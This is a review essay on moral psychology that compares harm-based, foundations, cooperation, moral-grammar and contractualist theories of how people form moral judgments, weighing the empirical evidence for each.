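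Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward ran a better test, in which people rated how wrong and how harmful various acts were. Some acts were plainly harmful, such as murder, some plainly harmless, such as taking a bus, and some offensive but apparently harmless, such as rubbing faeces on a Bible. Half the participants had plenty of time and were told to think carefully, while the other half had to answer quickly and intuitively. The hurried group saw more harm. If people invented victims afterwards to justify their disapproval, the group with more time should have seen more. In a related study, people took about 600 milliseconds to classify murder and rape as harmful, 700 for adultery and abuse, 800 for prostitution and lying, and 850 for disrespect and gossip. Their judgments of immorality followed much the same order.

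These results are good evidence that people see harm quickly, but they don't show that people see it first. Schein and Gray themselves think the influence runs both ways, so a person who finds an act wrong also becomes more likely to see a victim in it. A pluralist can accept this and add that the first reaction in the Bible case was about purity. A person could plausibly go on to imagine a victim in well under a second.

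The correlations have the same weakness. Perceived harm correlated at 0.70 with condemnation of purity violations such as selling one's soul, accounting for about half the variation in how strongly people condemned them. *Harm mediates the disgust immorality link* reports that in many cases involving gay marriage, sexual acts and blasphemy, disgust no longer predicted condemnation after controlling for perceived harm. But if calling an act harmful is partly a way of saying that it is wrong, controlling for perceived harm will weaken the link between disgust and condemnation whatever the true cause is.

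Other psychologists tried to separate these concerns by asking people about pain or suffering, injustice, impurity, disloyalty and disrespect for authority individually. They ran four studies, the later ones with participants from the United States and Greece. Injustice was a better predictor than suffering of how wrong an act seemed, and impurity and disrespect for authority also contributed substantially. Schein and Gray could answer that injustice damages a vulnerable party and is therefore harm in their sense.

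That answer invites the objection that perceived harm can stretch to fit any case. Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) complained that Gray and his co-authors had made harm the "essence" of morality, a term that implies nothing specific about psychological processes. In Schein and Gray's theory, the victim can be a soul, a future generation or the environment. They even suggest that it can be a value, as when an Indian interviewee said that a widow who ate "hot" food would lose her sanctity and suffer as a result. If purity itself can be the victim, violating purity is almost the same as harming it, and the theory no longer makes a claim that a pluralist would deny. Schein and Gray concede that nobody has tested this part of the theory. Their position is more defensible when they let participants say what seems harmful, because people could answer, quickly and consistently, that an act is wrong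 and hurts nobody, which would count against the theory. The researchers would have to decide beforehand which answers count as harm.

Even if the theory passes every such test, the harm template alone is not enough to predict every moral judgment. In some Brahman communities in India, an eldest son does serious wrong if he eats chicken after his father's funeral, because his vegetarian diet is supposed to free the father's soul from pollution. Someone with the harm template could predict this judgment if they knew about the belief, but not otherwise. Schein and Gray say that their theory does not yet specify which values a given culture holds. They offer a very short generator, and most of the information is in the inputs, such as beliefs about who can suffer and from what.

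### Five or six foundations

Haidt and Graham's moral foundations theory originally named five foundations, which are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) describes these as universal domains, each of which supposedly evolved in response to a recurring social challenge. A foundation produces a judgment through a quick feeling. For example, someone who sees a flag burning feels at once that it is wrong, and usually looks for reasons only afterwards. Culture and upbringing determine what triggers each foundation and how much it matters.

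Haidt, Graham and their colleagues apply five criteria to a proposed foundation. People must commonly express the concern when they judge how others treat third parties, and they must react to violations automatically and emotionally. The concern must be widespread across cultures. There should be signs that people are innately prepared to acquire it, such as its appearance in young children or in other primates. And there should be a plausible evolutionary account of how it helped our ancestors.

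Such criteria can rule out bad candidates, but they don't generate candidates or show when the list is complete. Researchers have already proposed adding liberty, honour and ownership. The theory is therefore closer to a list of items with rules for adding more than to a description that generates them, although its items are far more general than Frankena's.

Schein and Gray's sharper complaint is that explanations based on purity are nearly circular. If two people disagree about sex before marriage, a foundations theorist may say that one of them has a stronger purity foundation. But psychologists measure purity largely by asking about sex and religion, so this comes close to saying that the two disagree about sex because they disagree about sex. Schein and Gray would say that one of them thinks sex before marriage does more harm. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need cases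 where two people expect exactly the same consequences and still disagree.

Most of the evidence for the number of foundations comes from questionnaires. People rate how much they agree with statements such as "I believe chastity is an important virtue", and researchers use factor analysis to find groups of statements whose ratings correlate across people. If people who value obedience to parents also tend to value respect for teachers, both may reflect a single underlying factor. The first questionnaire led to the well-known finding that liberals prioritize care and fairness, while conservatives weigh all five foundations more evenly.

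The moral foundations questionnaire did less well as a measuring instrument. Cronbach's alpha is a statistic that approaches 1 when the answers on one scale agree closely, and researchers usually look for at least 0.70. In the figures that Musa and colleagues cite, it ranged from 0.24 for loyalty to 0.69 for fairness. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, tested the existing models on 11,496 people across five studies, and none fitted adequately. Their own model had seven foundations. It kept care and fairness but separated loyalty to one's clan from loyalty to one's country, and purity from sanctity.

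Results from other countries conflict. According to the review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, the five-factor model failed to converge in a study of 27 countries, meaning the calculation never settled on an answer. But *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* found the model stable in a study of 30 societies that used a short form of the questionnaire.

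In *Morality beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues revised the theory and built a second questionnaire with data from 25 populations. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) They split fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal shares) and proportionality (rewarding people for what they contribute). With care, loyalty, authority and purity, that makes six foundations. The split helps explain why two people who both care deeply about fairness can disagree about whether a team should share a bonus equally. Political conservatives tend to favour proportionality, while liberals tend to favour equality.

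However, Atari and colleagues partly chose the number six themselves. They began by writing 116 statements to cover the six foundations they had in mind, with separate sets for equality and proportionality. They later analysed 73 statements, using answers from 971 people in India, the United States and Iran. A standard check on the number of factors gave between five and seven, depending on the settings, and they specified six. Not every statement grouped with the foundation it was written for. One about the duty of well-off people to help the less fortunate was written for equality but grouped with the care statements.

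The populations were also less varied than the number of countries suggests. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) quotes the researchers as cautioning that only people educated enough to complete the surveys online took part. Later studies have found that the second questionnaire works reasonably well in Poland and Italy, but Musa and colleagues note evidence that loyalty to a group and loyalty to a country may again form separate factors, which would make seven. They also planned to test whether the factors fall into two larger clusters, one containing care and equality and the other containing the remaining foundations, which bind people into groups.

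Factor analysis finds the ways in which people differ, so these numbers don't measure the length of the generator. A study of human bodies would produce factors for height and weight but none for the number of legs, since nearly everybody has two. Similarly, a moral concern that everybody shared to the same degree would not appear as a factor. Two concerns with separate origins can also appear as one factor if the same upbringing or political party encourages both. The questionnaires are useful for describing moral disagreement, but they can't establish how many moral concerns all people share.

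### Seven problems of cooperation

Curry starts from game theory instead of questionnaires. His theory, morality-as-cooperation, defines morality as a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. A problem of cooperation is a situation in which everyone involved can end up better off, and game theorists have identified several kinds with different solutions. These solutions include evolved instincts and invented institutions, which give people a motive to cooperate and a standard for judging others. Curry expects people to approve of each solution wherever the problem it solves arises.

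Respect for property shows how such a derivation goes. Suppose two animals want a fruit worth 10 points to either of them, and the loser of a fight suffers injuries worth 30 points. If both fight and each wins half the time, each can expect

$$\frac{10 - 30}{2} = -10$$

points. Now suppose they follow the rule that whoever found the fruit keeps it. The latecomer gets nothing by walking away, but that is better than an expected loss of 10, and the owner gets the full 10. Neither gains by breaking the rule, and nobody gets hurt.

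The derivation is incomplete. In this simple game, the rule that the latecomer always takes the fruit is equally stable, because an owner who expected a fight would do better to leave. Game theory explains why some convention is worth having, but explaining why people favour the possessor requires something more, perhaps that owners are usually better placed to defend what they hold.

The current list has six other solutions. People help relatives, who share their genes, and they coordinate with their group for mutual benefit. They return favours and punish free riders. They settle some contests by displaying strength, which Curry connects with bravery, and by giving way to the stronger party, which he connects with respect for superiors. They also divide disputed goods instead of fighting over them, which is fairness. Curry thinks that the foundations theorists confuse fairness with reciprocity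 and leave out bravery, property and special duties to family. He rejects care and purity as basic concerns because neither corresponds to a specific kind of cooperation.

He can at least explain why an item is on his list, which is an advantage over the foundations theorists. But the theory doesn't fix the number of items at seven. He has used seven kinds of cooperation so far and expects game theorists to find more.

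### Sixty societies, then 256

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for societies that disapprove of any of the seven behaviours. They sampled 60 societies from six regions of the world, using an archive of ethnographies, the reports that anthropologists write after living among a people. For each society, at least one trained ethnographer had stayed more than a year and knew the language. Searches of the archive produced 3,460 paragraphs about morality, from 603 sources published over about 300 years. They then recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad.

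Of the 962 observations, 961 were positive. The table below gives the results for each behaviour and a measure of how well the coders agreed before discussing their differences.

| Behaviour | Initial agreement (kappa) | Positive observations | Societies, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 0.52 | 214 | 47 |
| Helping the group | 0.47 | 127 | 44 |
| Reciprocating | 0.66 | 151 | 43 |
| Being brave | 0.65 | 101 | 32 |
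| Respecting superiors | 0.56 | 133 | 35 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 0.14 | 17 | 9 |
| Respecting property | 0.75 | 218 | 54 |

The one negative observation came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired a man for stealing openly because it showed he was not afraid of other people's power. Seven other paragraphs recorded that the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

Two of the authors coded all the paragraphs. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, coded the 1,426 that the authors had marked as relevant. The two sets of codes agreed on 8,704 of 9,982 decisions, or 87 per cent. Coders who marked paragraphs at random, each at their own usual rate, would have agreed about 70 per cent of the time, because most paragraphs don't mention most of the behaviours. Kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58 overall.

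Agreement on fairness was only 0.14. At least one side saw fairness in 207 paragraphs, but both saw it in only 22. The third coder had counted praise for sharing in general, whereas under the theory sharing counts as fairness only if it settles or prevents a dispute. The coders resolved all their disagreements by discussion. They had disagreed about whether a behaviour appeared in a paragraph, never about whether it was presented as good or bad, so the near-total absence of negative cases doesn't depend on how the disagreements were resolved.

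However, nine societies is a small sample for claiming that a rule of fairness is universal. If a quarter of all societies disapproved of dividing disputed goods, a random sample of nine would still include none of them about 7.5 per cent of the time. The evidence is much better for family and property.

A more serious weakness is that the researchers wrote the codebook from the theory. Coders looked for only seven behaviours, so the study could have shown that some society condemns one of them, but not that the seven cover morality. Some of the instructions also made approval easy to find. A mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as positive, and under the entry on stealing, it was enough that people not steal from their own group. Words such as "theft" and "cowardice" contain a judgment, which may be the ethnographer's.

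Revenge is an awkward case because the codebook counts avenging a relative's death as helping family, yet an earlier survey cited by Curry and colleagues found vengeance by kin groups legitimate in only 90 of 168 societies. Curry and colleagues allow that people may condemn one form of cooperation when it gets in the way of a larger one, such as peace within the group. They similarly explain the Chuuk thief by saying that admiration for dominance outweighed respect for property. Either explanation may be right, but if researchers can always name the larger form of cooperation afterwards, they can stretch "cooperation" in the same way as "harm".

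Researchers have since extended the survey to another 196 societies, for a total of 256. They compiled a dictionary of words for the seven morals and had a computer count those words in accounts of each society's morality. They again found most of the seven in most societies and in every region, with minor differences by region and by how people obtained their food. The results also matched the earlier hand-coding well enough for the researchers to consider the method valid. This makes it unlikely that the first sample was a fluke. But the dictionary came from the same theory as the codebook, so the method could not detect morals outside the seven.

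Several critics say people have more moral concerns than these. In a comment on the 60-society study, the psychologist Paul Bloom points out that people everywhere care about how others treat the dead and whom they have sex with. He argues that people who are outraged at a man for having sex with a pig aren't really worried that he is a bad cooperator. Bloom also thinks that punching a stranger in the face would get someone in trouble anywhere in the world, and that the rule against it may be closer to the core of morality than bravery is. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban point to moral rules that seem to make everyone worse off, such as the ban on selling kidneys, which prevents trades that both sides want.

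Curry and colleagues answer that people condemn hitting someone unprovoked but approve of it as punishment or self-defence, and that cooperation explains the difference. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks injury alone makes an act wrong, though Schein and Gray can say that people see the attacker as an agent and not as a vulnerable victim. Curry and colleagues' answer about the dead is weaker. They suggest that people moralise the disposal of corpses because corpses can spread disease. That might explain a duty to bury a body promptly, but it doesn't obviously explain why people mind gravediggers laughing at the body.

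Even a complete list would not solve Ross's problem of conflicting duties. Curry and colleagues had the impression that family came before group in some societies and after it in others, but their data could not measure this. If each society ranked the seven kinds of cooperation in a fixed order, stating which of the 5,040 possible orders it used would take only about 12.3 bits. But how people resolve real conflicts probably also depends on how much is at stake. A person might steal bread for a starving child but not a car for a cousin, and a description that covered such cases would need many more bits.

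### Elements and molecules

Curry and others have a proposal for getting many values out of a few. They treat the seven kinds of cooperative morality as elements that combine into more complex "molecules", as chemical elements do. Seven elements form

$$\binom{7}{2} = \frac{7 \times 6}{2} = 21$$

pairs, and there are 120 possible combinations of two or more. The duty to help one's family and the duty to avenge injuries combine into blood revenge. Family and respect for superiors give filial piety, a special duty to honour one's parents. Helping one's group and returning favours give friendship. The proposal's supporters suggested a moral for each of the 21 pairs, searched popular and scholarly writing for an example that people regarded as good, and found one every time.

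The pairs don't determine which rule they produce. If they did, as in chemistry, this would be an excellent case of a short generator with a long catalogue. Family and fairness supposedly yield gavelkind, an old custom of dividing a dead man's property equally among his sons. Family and property supposedly yield primogeniture, in which the firstborn inherits, on the reasoning that the eldest child came first. But family and property could just as easily yield a rule against stealing from relatives, or a rule that a family should own its land jointly.

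The way the elements combine also varies. In blood revenge, someone takes revenge on behalf of their family. In fraternity, which combines family with group, people treat members of their group as brothers. In diplomacy, which combines group with fairness, groups divide the disputed goods. A full description would have to state how the two elements combine as well as what they are. Choosing one of 21 pairs takes about 4.4 bits, but the instructions for combining its elements might take more, and nobody has written those down.

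For now, the molecules mostly label morals that were already known. The search was also very likely to succeed, since it needed only one example for each pair and could draw on literature from the whole world. A harder test would be to take morals collected by someone else and ask coders who had not heard of the theory to break them down into elements. Better still, researchers could use the theory to predict where a molecule will be absent. In the survey of vengeance, blood revenge was a moral duty in only 38 of 168 societies, so the presence of both elements is not enough to produce it. If researchers could say in advance which conditions, such as a lack of courts, produce a duty of revenge, the combination would help explain that duty.

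### Objects before values

Beal (2020) argues in *What Are the Irreducible Basic Elements of Morality?* that monists and pluralists, who disagree about how many basic moral values there are, both wrongly assume that values are the basic elements of morality. Beal thinks that values cannot adequately explain moral phenomena, and that the basic elements are "ontological frames". According to *Cognition in moral space*, which develops the idea, a frame defines the subjects and objects in a situation and the proper relation between them.

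Beal's dissertation, *Raskolnikov's Confession*, gives everyday examples. A woman takes on responsibilities by being a sister, a soldier or a citizen, and which of these matter at a given moment can change with her memory, attention and mood. Two people who disagree about abortion may care equally about protecting children but differ over whether a fetus is one. A questionnaire might wrongly record this disagreement as a difference in how strongly they value care.

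Like Schein and Gray, Beal thinks that a moral judgment depends heavily on whom a person sees as capable of acting or suffering, but he goes further by treating abstract values as a side effect. *Cognition in moral space* proposes that people place what they perceive along a few morally relevant dimensions, and that their judgments follow from those positions without the use of rules or values. This might make for a very short generator, but only if the dimensions are few and an equally short description explains how people decide where a fetus, a flag or a brother belongs on them.

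## Short procedures that compute moral judgments: moral grammar and simulated agreement

Linguists explain people's sense of what is grammatical with a finite set of rules that covers an unlimited number of sentences. Some researchers think moral judgment works similarly. On their view, people share a procedure that turns a description of a case into a verdict, rather than a list of concerns such as harm and loyalty. If they are right, a short procedure could produce verdicts on an unlimited number of cases.

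People judge cases they have never encountered before. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) reports Americans' judgments about when someone may jump a queue. Only 5 per cent would let a traveller skip to the front because of a flight leaving in three hours, but 88 per cent would let a diabetic who urgently needed sugar order first. Hardly anyone can have learned a separate rule for each of these cases.

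### From a case to a verdict

*Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke, 1998) is an early statement of the idea that people have a moral grammar. John Mikhail, a legal scholar, developed the idea in *Universal moral grammar* (2007), where he treats ordinary people as intuitive lawyers. On his account, someone who hears a story first works out what happened in what order, what caused what, and which effects were good or bad for whom, and then decides which effects the agent was aiming at. Since nobody can see an intention, Mikhail suggests that people start from something like a presumption of innocence and assume, unless they have evidence otherwise, that the agent wanted the good effect and not the bad one.

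Rules about what is forbidden or permitted then apply to this structure. Mikhail thinks two rules known to lawyers can explain an indefinitely large class of cases. The prohibition of intentional battery forbids purposely or knowingly making harmful contact with someone who has not consented. Under the principle of double effect, an otherwise wrong act may be permissible if the agent aims only at its good effects, does not use the bad effects as a means to them, does enough good to outweigh the bad, and has no better option.

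Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five men. Ned can throw a switch that sends it onto a side track, which rejoins the main line before reaching the five. A heavy man is standing on the side track, and hitting him will slow the trolley enough for the five to escape. Oscar has the same switch and track, but a heavy object on his side track will slow the trolley, and a man happens to be standing in front of the object. If either throws the switch, one man dies and five live.

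In Ned's case, throwing the switch sends the trolley into the man, and that collision brings about the rescue. The plan would fail if the man were not there, so Ned has to intend the collision as a means. In Oscar's case, the trolley's collision with the object brings about the rescue, and the man's death is a side effect that contributes nothing to it. Both agents knowingly cause harmful contact without consent, so the prohibition of battery applies to both. The principle of double effect then excuses Oscar but not Ned.

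Surveys have found a small difference in the predicted direction, with roughly half of participants accepting Ned's act and around six in ten accepting Oscar's. This pair is a cleaner test than the more famous comparison between throwing a switch and pushing a man off a footbridge, because Ned and Oscar perform exactly the same physical action. But if the two rules were the whole procedure, it would be odd for half the participants to accept Ned's act, since English speakers don't divide evenly over whether "cat the" is a good phrase.

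Moral grammarians have a stronger argument against the view that moral judgments are simply feelings. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) report in *Our multi system moral psychology* that moral grammarians point out that moral judgment requires computations over representations of agents and intentions. Someone who feels worse about Ned than about Oscar must already have told the two cases apart. This is a good reason to think that people analyze causes and intentions in some way, though a much looser analysis than Mikhail's might be enough. Mikhail's main rival, Joshua Greene, explains the same judgments by emotional responses inherited from primate ancestors, combined with a general capacity for abstract reasoning.

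Mikhail's two rules take about a hundred words to state, but applying them requires further judgments about what words such as "consent" and "outweigh" cover. A boxer consents to being punched but presumably not to being bitten, and it may be unclear whether a patient who signed a form while drunk has consented. Courts have written many volumes on such questions. Mikhail draws his test cases from contract and agency law as well as criminal law, so a complete grammar would need many more rules.

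### Whether children could learn the rules

Mikhail's argument that some of the grammar is innate, called the argument from the poverty of the moral stimulus, follows one that Noam Chomsky made about language. Young children already treat a deliberate injury differently from an accidental one, and four- and five-year-olds think an accomplice deserves a lighter punishment than the main culprit. Few parents teach these distinctions, and most adults could not state the principle of double effect. Mikhail concludes that children know more than they could have learned from the examples they meet, so some of the knowledge must be innate. He describes the evidence for an innate moral faculty as modest and inconclusive.

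The philosopher Shaun Nichols, whose *Rational Rules* appeared in 2021, replies that children could learn many such distinctions by ordinary statistical reasoning. Suppose a child is unsure whether a rule forbids only breaking other people's toys or also letting them get broken. Suppose too that the wider rule covers twice as many kinds of incident, half of them cases of breaking and half of letting. If the wider rule were in force and adults scolded at random, the chance that ten scoldings in a row would all concern breaking would be

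$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024}$$

whereas under the narrower rule it would be certain. A child who began with no preference should now favour the narrower rule by 1,024 to 1, although nobody has ever mentioned that letting a toy get broken is allowed. Nichols and his colleagues found that adults who saw examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule generalised in roughly this way.

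This answers the most puzzling part of Mikhail's argument, which is how children learn what a rule does not forbid. Children also hear plenty of verdicts, but Mikhail's defenders can still say that children lack the right kind of evidence. Nichols has focused on the difference between doing something and allowing it, and children must hear far fewer scoldings that depend on whether a harm was a means or a side effect. His learners also need to have both versions of the rule in mind before scoldings can be evidence for one over the other, so they already need concepts such as agent, cause and intention.

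If Nichols is right, the generator contains those concepts and a general method of learning, and the child learns the rules from experience. The grammar is then part of the inputs rather than the generator, but it is no shorter.

### Agreement in place of rules

The rule against battery uses consent to distinguish surgery from assault. Contractualists base all of morality on consent, defining morality as what rational people looking for mutual benefit would agree to. John Rawls imagined these people choosing principles without knowing what position in society they would have, while T. M. Scanlon asked which principles nobody could reasonably reject. Psychologists have begun to treat these theories of how people should act as hypotheses about how people actually make moral judgments.

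*Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025) separates three such hypotheses, about why morality evolved, how the moral mind is organised, and what kinds of reasoning people use. Any one of them could be true without the others. For instance, natural selection could have favoured fair dealing by giving people strong feelings about cheats, without anybody imagining a negotiation.

The evolutionary hypothesis tries to explain why people behave as if they were bound by a contract they never signed. A description of Baumard's *The Origins of Fairness* compares this problem to the one Darwin solved with natural selection, which was why plants and animals look designed when they had no designer. *A mutualistic approach to morality* (Baumard, André and Sperber, 2013) traces fairness to the way people choose partners. Someone who keeps too much of a shared catch soon has nobody to hunt with,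 and someone who gives too much away gains little from each hunt.

André, Debove and colleagues (2022) turned this into a mathematical model of two individuals, each of whom has to weigh the immediate gain from an interaction against its later effect on their reputation. In the model, evolution settles on a rule from bargaining theory, the Nash bargaining solution. In its simplest form, the rule picks the deal that maximises

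$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2)$$

where u₁ and u₂ are what the two parties get from the deal, and d₁ and d₂ are what each would get without one. Suppose Ann and Bill can share £100 if they work together. If neither has anything else to do, the product is largest at £50 each. If Ann could earn £40 elsewhere, it is largest when she gets £70 and Bill gets £30, because each is then £30 better off than without the deal.

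The Nash solution differs from maximising total welfare. *Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues) gives the example of ten tokens, each worth $1 to one person and $2 to another. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person would never agree to it. The Nash solution gives each person five tokens. The total is only $15, but the split is probably closer to most people's idea of fairness.

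André and colleagues believe that this one logic explains duties to relatives, respect for property, punishment, obedience to authority and the ban on violence. They are therefore monists, like Schein and Gray, but they explain morality by mutual benefit rather than harm. If the derivations work, their description is much shorter than Curry's list of seven kinds of cooperation. A model of two individuals dividing a gain supports their account of fairness better than their account of obedience.

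### Shortcuts to a bargain

People don't have time to negotiate everything. Sydney Levine, Nick Chater, Joshua Tenenbaum and Fiery Cushman propose that people instead use shortcuts that approximate the result of a negotiation with a reasonable amount of time and effort, a theory they call resource-rational contractualism. People can imagine the negotiation, or reuse the result of an old one, instead of holding a new one. They can also settle something more general than the case at hand, such as how much weight to give each person's welfare, or a rule for all cases of that kind. Combining these options gives nine methods.

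| What people settle | By actually negotiating | By imagining the negotiation | By reusing earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|
| This one case | Talking it through | Virtual bargaining | Following precedent |
| How much each person's welfare counts | Negotiating the weights | Inferring what weights an act implies | Applying familiar weights |
| A general rule | Passing a law | Universalization | Following the rule |

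The theory treats moral rules as useful shortcuts, not as the foundation of morality. The prohibition of battery could be an old bargain that people now apply without thinking, and weighing five lives against one could be another shortcut. The theory also explains why people sometimes drop a rule, which they should do when a new negotiation would clearly produce a different result.

Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource‐Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, tested whether people choose between methods in this way. They varied the stakes in a case where breaking a rule could benefit everyone. About a third of participants kept to the rule whatever the stakes, a third always judged by the likely bargain, and a third switched from the rule to the bargain as the stakes rose. Only this last group behaved quite as the theory requires, although the others may have found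 one method good enough for every case they saw.

### What if everyone felt free to do it?

Universalization means asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same thing. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, studied it using "threshold problems", where an act is harmless if a few people do it but disastrous if many do. In one story, twenty holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a powerful new hook comes on the market. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens. If more than seven do, the fish die out by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook. The researchers varied how many of the others also wanted to, but made clear that those others would not actually use it.

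On a simple calculation of consequences, the wishes of people who are not going to act make no difference. Universalization makes them crucial. Levine and colleagues write the probability that someone finds the act acceptable as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\tau(U(0) - U(n)) + \beta}}$$

where n is the number of people who would use the hook if they felt free to, U(n) is everyone's total welfare if they all did, τ measures how strongly welfare affects the judgment, and β is a general leaning towards yes or no. Take τ = 1 and β = 0. If three people want the hook and their using it would add 2 units of welfare, the probability is 0.88. If ten want it and their using it would cost 2 units, the probability is 0.12. John's own act has the same effect on the lake either way.

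The formula counts only people who want to do the act, because counting everyone would sometimes give the wrong answer. If everyone became a dentist, society would collapse, but becoming a dentist is not wrong, because most people who are free to do it don't want to.

The researchers compared this model with several others. A person who follows existing rules would ignore the number of interested people. Someone who expected all of them to use the hook would object most when their number was near the threshold, where one more hook could ruin the lake, and would object less when there were enough of them to ruin it anyway. Someone who follows social norms would respond to what others disapprove of, regardless of the threshold. According to Le Pargneux's review, people's judgments depended on the number of interested people, on whether there was a threshold, and on how everyone at the lake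 would fare. Only universalization accounted for all three effects. Children aged 4 to 11 also responded to the number of interested people.

In another part of the study, participants read about various wrongs and marked which explanations they found convincing. For threshold problems, 77 per cent of responses accepted "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad", compared with 32 per cent for unfairness, 20 per cent for harm to someone and 9 per cent for a failure to help more people. But 52 per cent also accepted the first explanation for plain cases of harm, such as hitting a person, even though hitting someone is bad no matter how many people do it. People may accept the phrase as a general criticism of any wrong, so their judgments about the hook are better evidence than their explanations.

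The answer universalization gives depends on how one describes the act, a weakness philosophers have long discussed in connection with Kant. If everyone felt free to use the new hook, the fish would die out, but if everyone felt free to use it as long as fewer than two others were doing so, the lake would be fine and John could go ahead. The formula takes the description as given, and the fishing story supplies an obvious one. Outside the laboratory, people have to decide which features of an act belong in its description, and that decision may be a large part of the moral question.

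### Painting the neighbour's house

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, studied virtual bargaining, in which people ask what the parties would agree to if they could talk. In the study's scenario, a wealthy stranger offers Hank money to damage his neighbour's property without permission, such as by painting the house blue, pouring bleach on the lawn or demolishing the building. The offers ranged from $100 to $1 million, and in one version the stranger instead threatened to kill Hank's son. Each of the 360 participants judged ten kinds of damage at a single offer. Another hundred people estimated how much money an owner would want in exchange for allowing each kind of damage.

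Larger offers made an act more acceptable and larger demands for compensation made it less so, which would not happen if people applied only the rule against interfering with property. However, about 60 per cent of participants rejected every case they saw, consistent with the strict rule. Both effects remained among the other 123.

People who simply added up costs and benefits would also respond to the same two amounts, so the researchers asked what Hank should do with the money. Many participants favoured splitting it evenly with the neighbour, and others favoured paying roughly what the owner would have demanded. In a follow-up with 163 participants, Hank could paint the house of a stranger named Steve for $1 million, and he had read about Carol, whose house someone else had repainted by mistake. About 42 per cent thought Hank should accept and pay only Steve, and another 42 per cent thought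 he should refuse. Nobody wanted him to pay only Carol, and fewer than 2 per cent wanted him to give the money to charity, which would probably have done the most good.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that people just maximise welfare. They are weaker evidence of an imagined negotiation, because anyone who thinks people should pay for the damage they do would also pay Steve and not Carol. The researchers then described the neighbour either as reasonable and likely to agree, or as unreasonable and likely to refuse. The description made a borderline difference with 145 participants (p = 0.055), but with 582, participants were clearly much more willing to let Hank paint and share the money when the neighbour was reasonable. The story revealed how the neighbour would probably answer, so participants didn't need to simulate a discussion to find out. Le Pargneux likewise thinks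 it unclear whether people in such studies imagine a negotiation or go straight to an arrangement that suits both sides.

Levine and colleagues suggest that even the strict rule-followers might be bargaining, either because they expect the neighbour to be furious or because they give extra weight to keeping rules in general. If refusals can also be explained as bargaining, the theory risks fitting any result. They propose a test in which these participants are told that the neighbour would gladly take the money but is out of town and cannot be asked. Participants who were bargaining should then accept breaking the rule, while those who were following it should still refuse.

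In other experiments, people judged others by tacit agreements. Le Pargneux, Chater and Zeitoun ran five experiments with 3,636 participants. In one game, two players could earn unequal rewards if they coordinated, without talking, on which of them should press a button, and the roll of a coloured die offered an obvious way to decide. Observers judged a player more harshly for going against the die, and more favourably for following it, than for making the same move when the die gave no guidance. This is close to what theorists call we-reasoning, in which people ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" We-reasoning is not a specifically moral ability, because it helps people carry a sofa downstairs together as well as share money fairly. Much of the other evidence comes from Michael Tomasello's work on how young children treat joint commitments.

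### What the procedure takes in

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, who want AI systems to use the same set of shortcuts, put the whole theory in one line. An agent should choose the method m that maximises

$$E\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\right]$$

Here xₘ is the arrangement the method arrives at, Δuᵢ is how much party i gains from it compared with no cooperation, C is the cost of using the method, and E is the average over what the agent is unsure about. The formula is short, but no one could reach any moral judgment with it alone.

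The formula needs a scale for comparing people's gains. Counting Bill's gains in pence instead of pounds makes every product a hundred times larger, so the best deal stays the same. But once the formula subtracts a cost, the choice of units can change which method comes out best. The economist Ken Binmore, whose theory Le Pargneux also reviews, thinks that culture supplies the scale. In his account, people everywhere judge fairness by asking what they would agree to if chance were about to reassign their identities, but each society compares people's gains by its own standard, which preserves accidents of past power.

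The parties' interests are a much larger input. Participants gave very different estimates of what an owner would want in return for having a mailbox repainted, and Levine and colleagues point out that somebody's grandfather might have carved it. Predicting a bargain requires knowing what people care about, including beauty, friendship, family history and most of the other things on Frankena's list. The procedure might explain moral judgments in terms of these values, but it does not explain the values.

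Some interests depend on moral opinions. Suppose a man is deeply upset that two women in his town are getting married. If his distress counts as a harm, the imagined bargain may forbid the wedding or require the couple to compensate him, and the result will simply reflect the moral opinion he started with. If it doesn't count, the procedure needs a rule for which wishes to exclude, and that rule is itself a moral judgment. Contractualist philosophers disagree about whether to allow spite and envy into the bargain for much the same reason.

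Bargaining positions raise a similar problem. A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint is better off than if he had been shot, and the robber gains too, so compared with a shooting, the robbery is a deal that benefits both. To condemn it, we have to compare it with the robber leaving the man alone. Levine, Franklin and colleagues require agreements to be free of coercion and deception, which gives the right answer but relies on an idea of what people may not do to each other.

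Even without threats, it is unclear how far people accept the advantages of a strong position. Le Pargneux and Cushman wrote twelve scenarios in which one of two people had to do something unpleasant for both to benefit; for example, two colleagues sharing a cab had to decide whom to drop off first. In five experiments, participants' moral judgments favoured whoever had more bargaining power. But Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, asked people about two outcomes that bargaining theory recommends, and over 80 per cent considered one of them immoral. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, argue that judgments about unequal parties depend on standards of fairness that go beyond strategic self-interest. Levine, Chater and colleagues accept that their theory does not readily explain why many people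 object when a desperate worker agrees to a miserable wage, or why people think that those with no bargaining power still have rights. They also leave out victimless wrongs, such as consensual incest.

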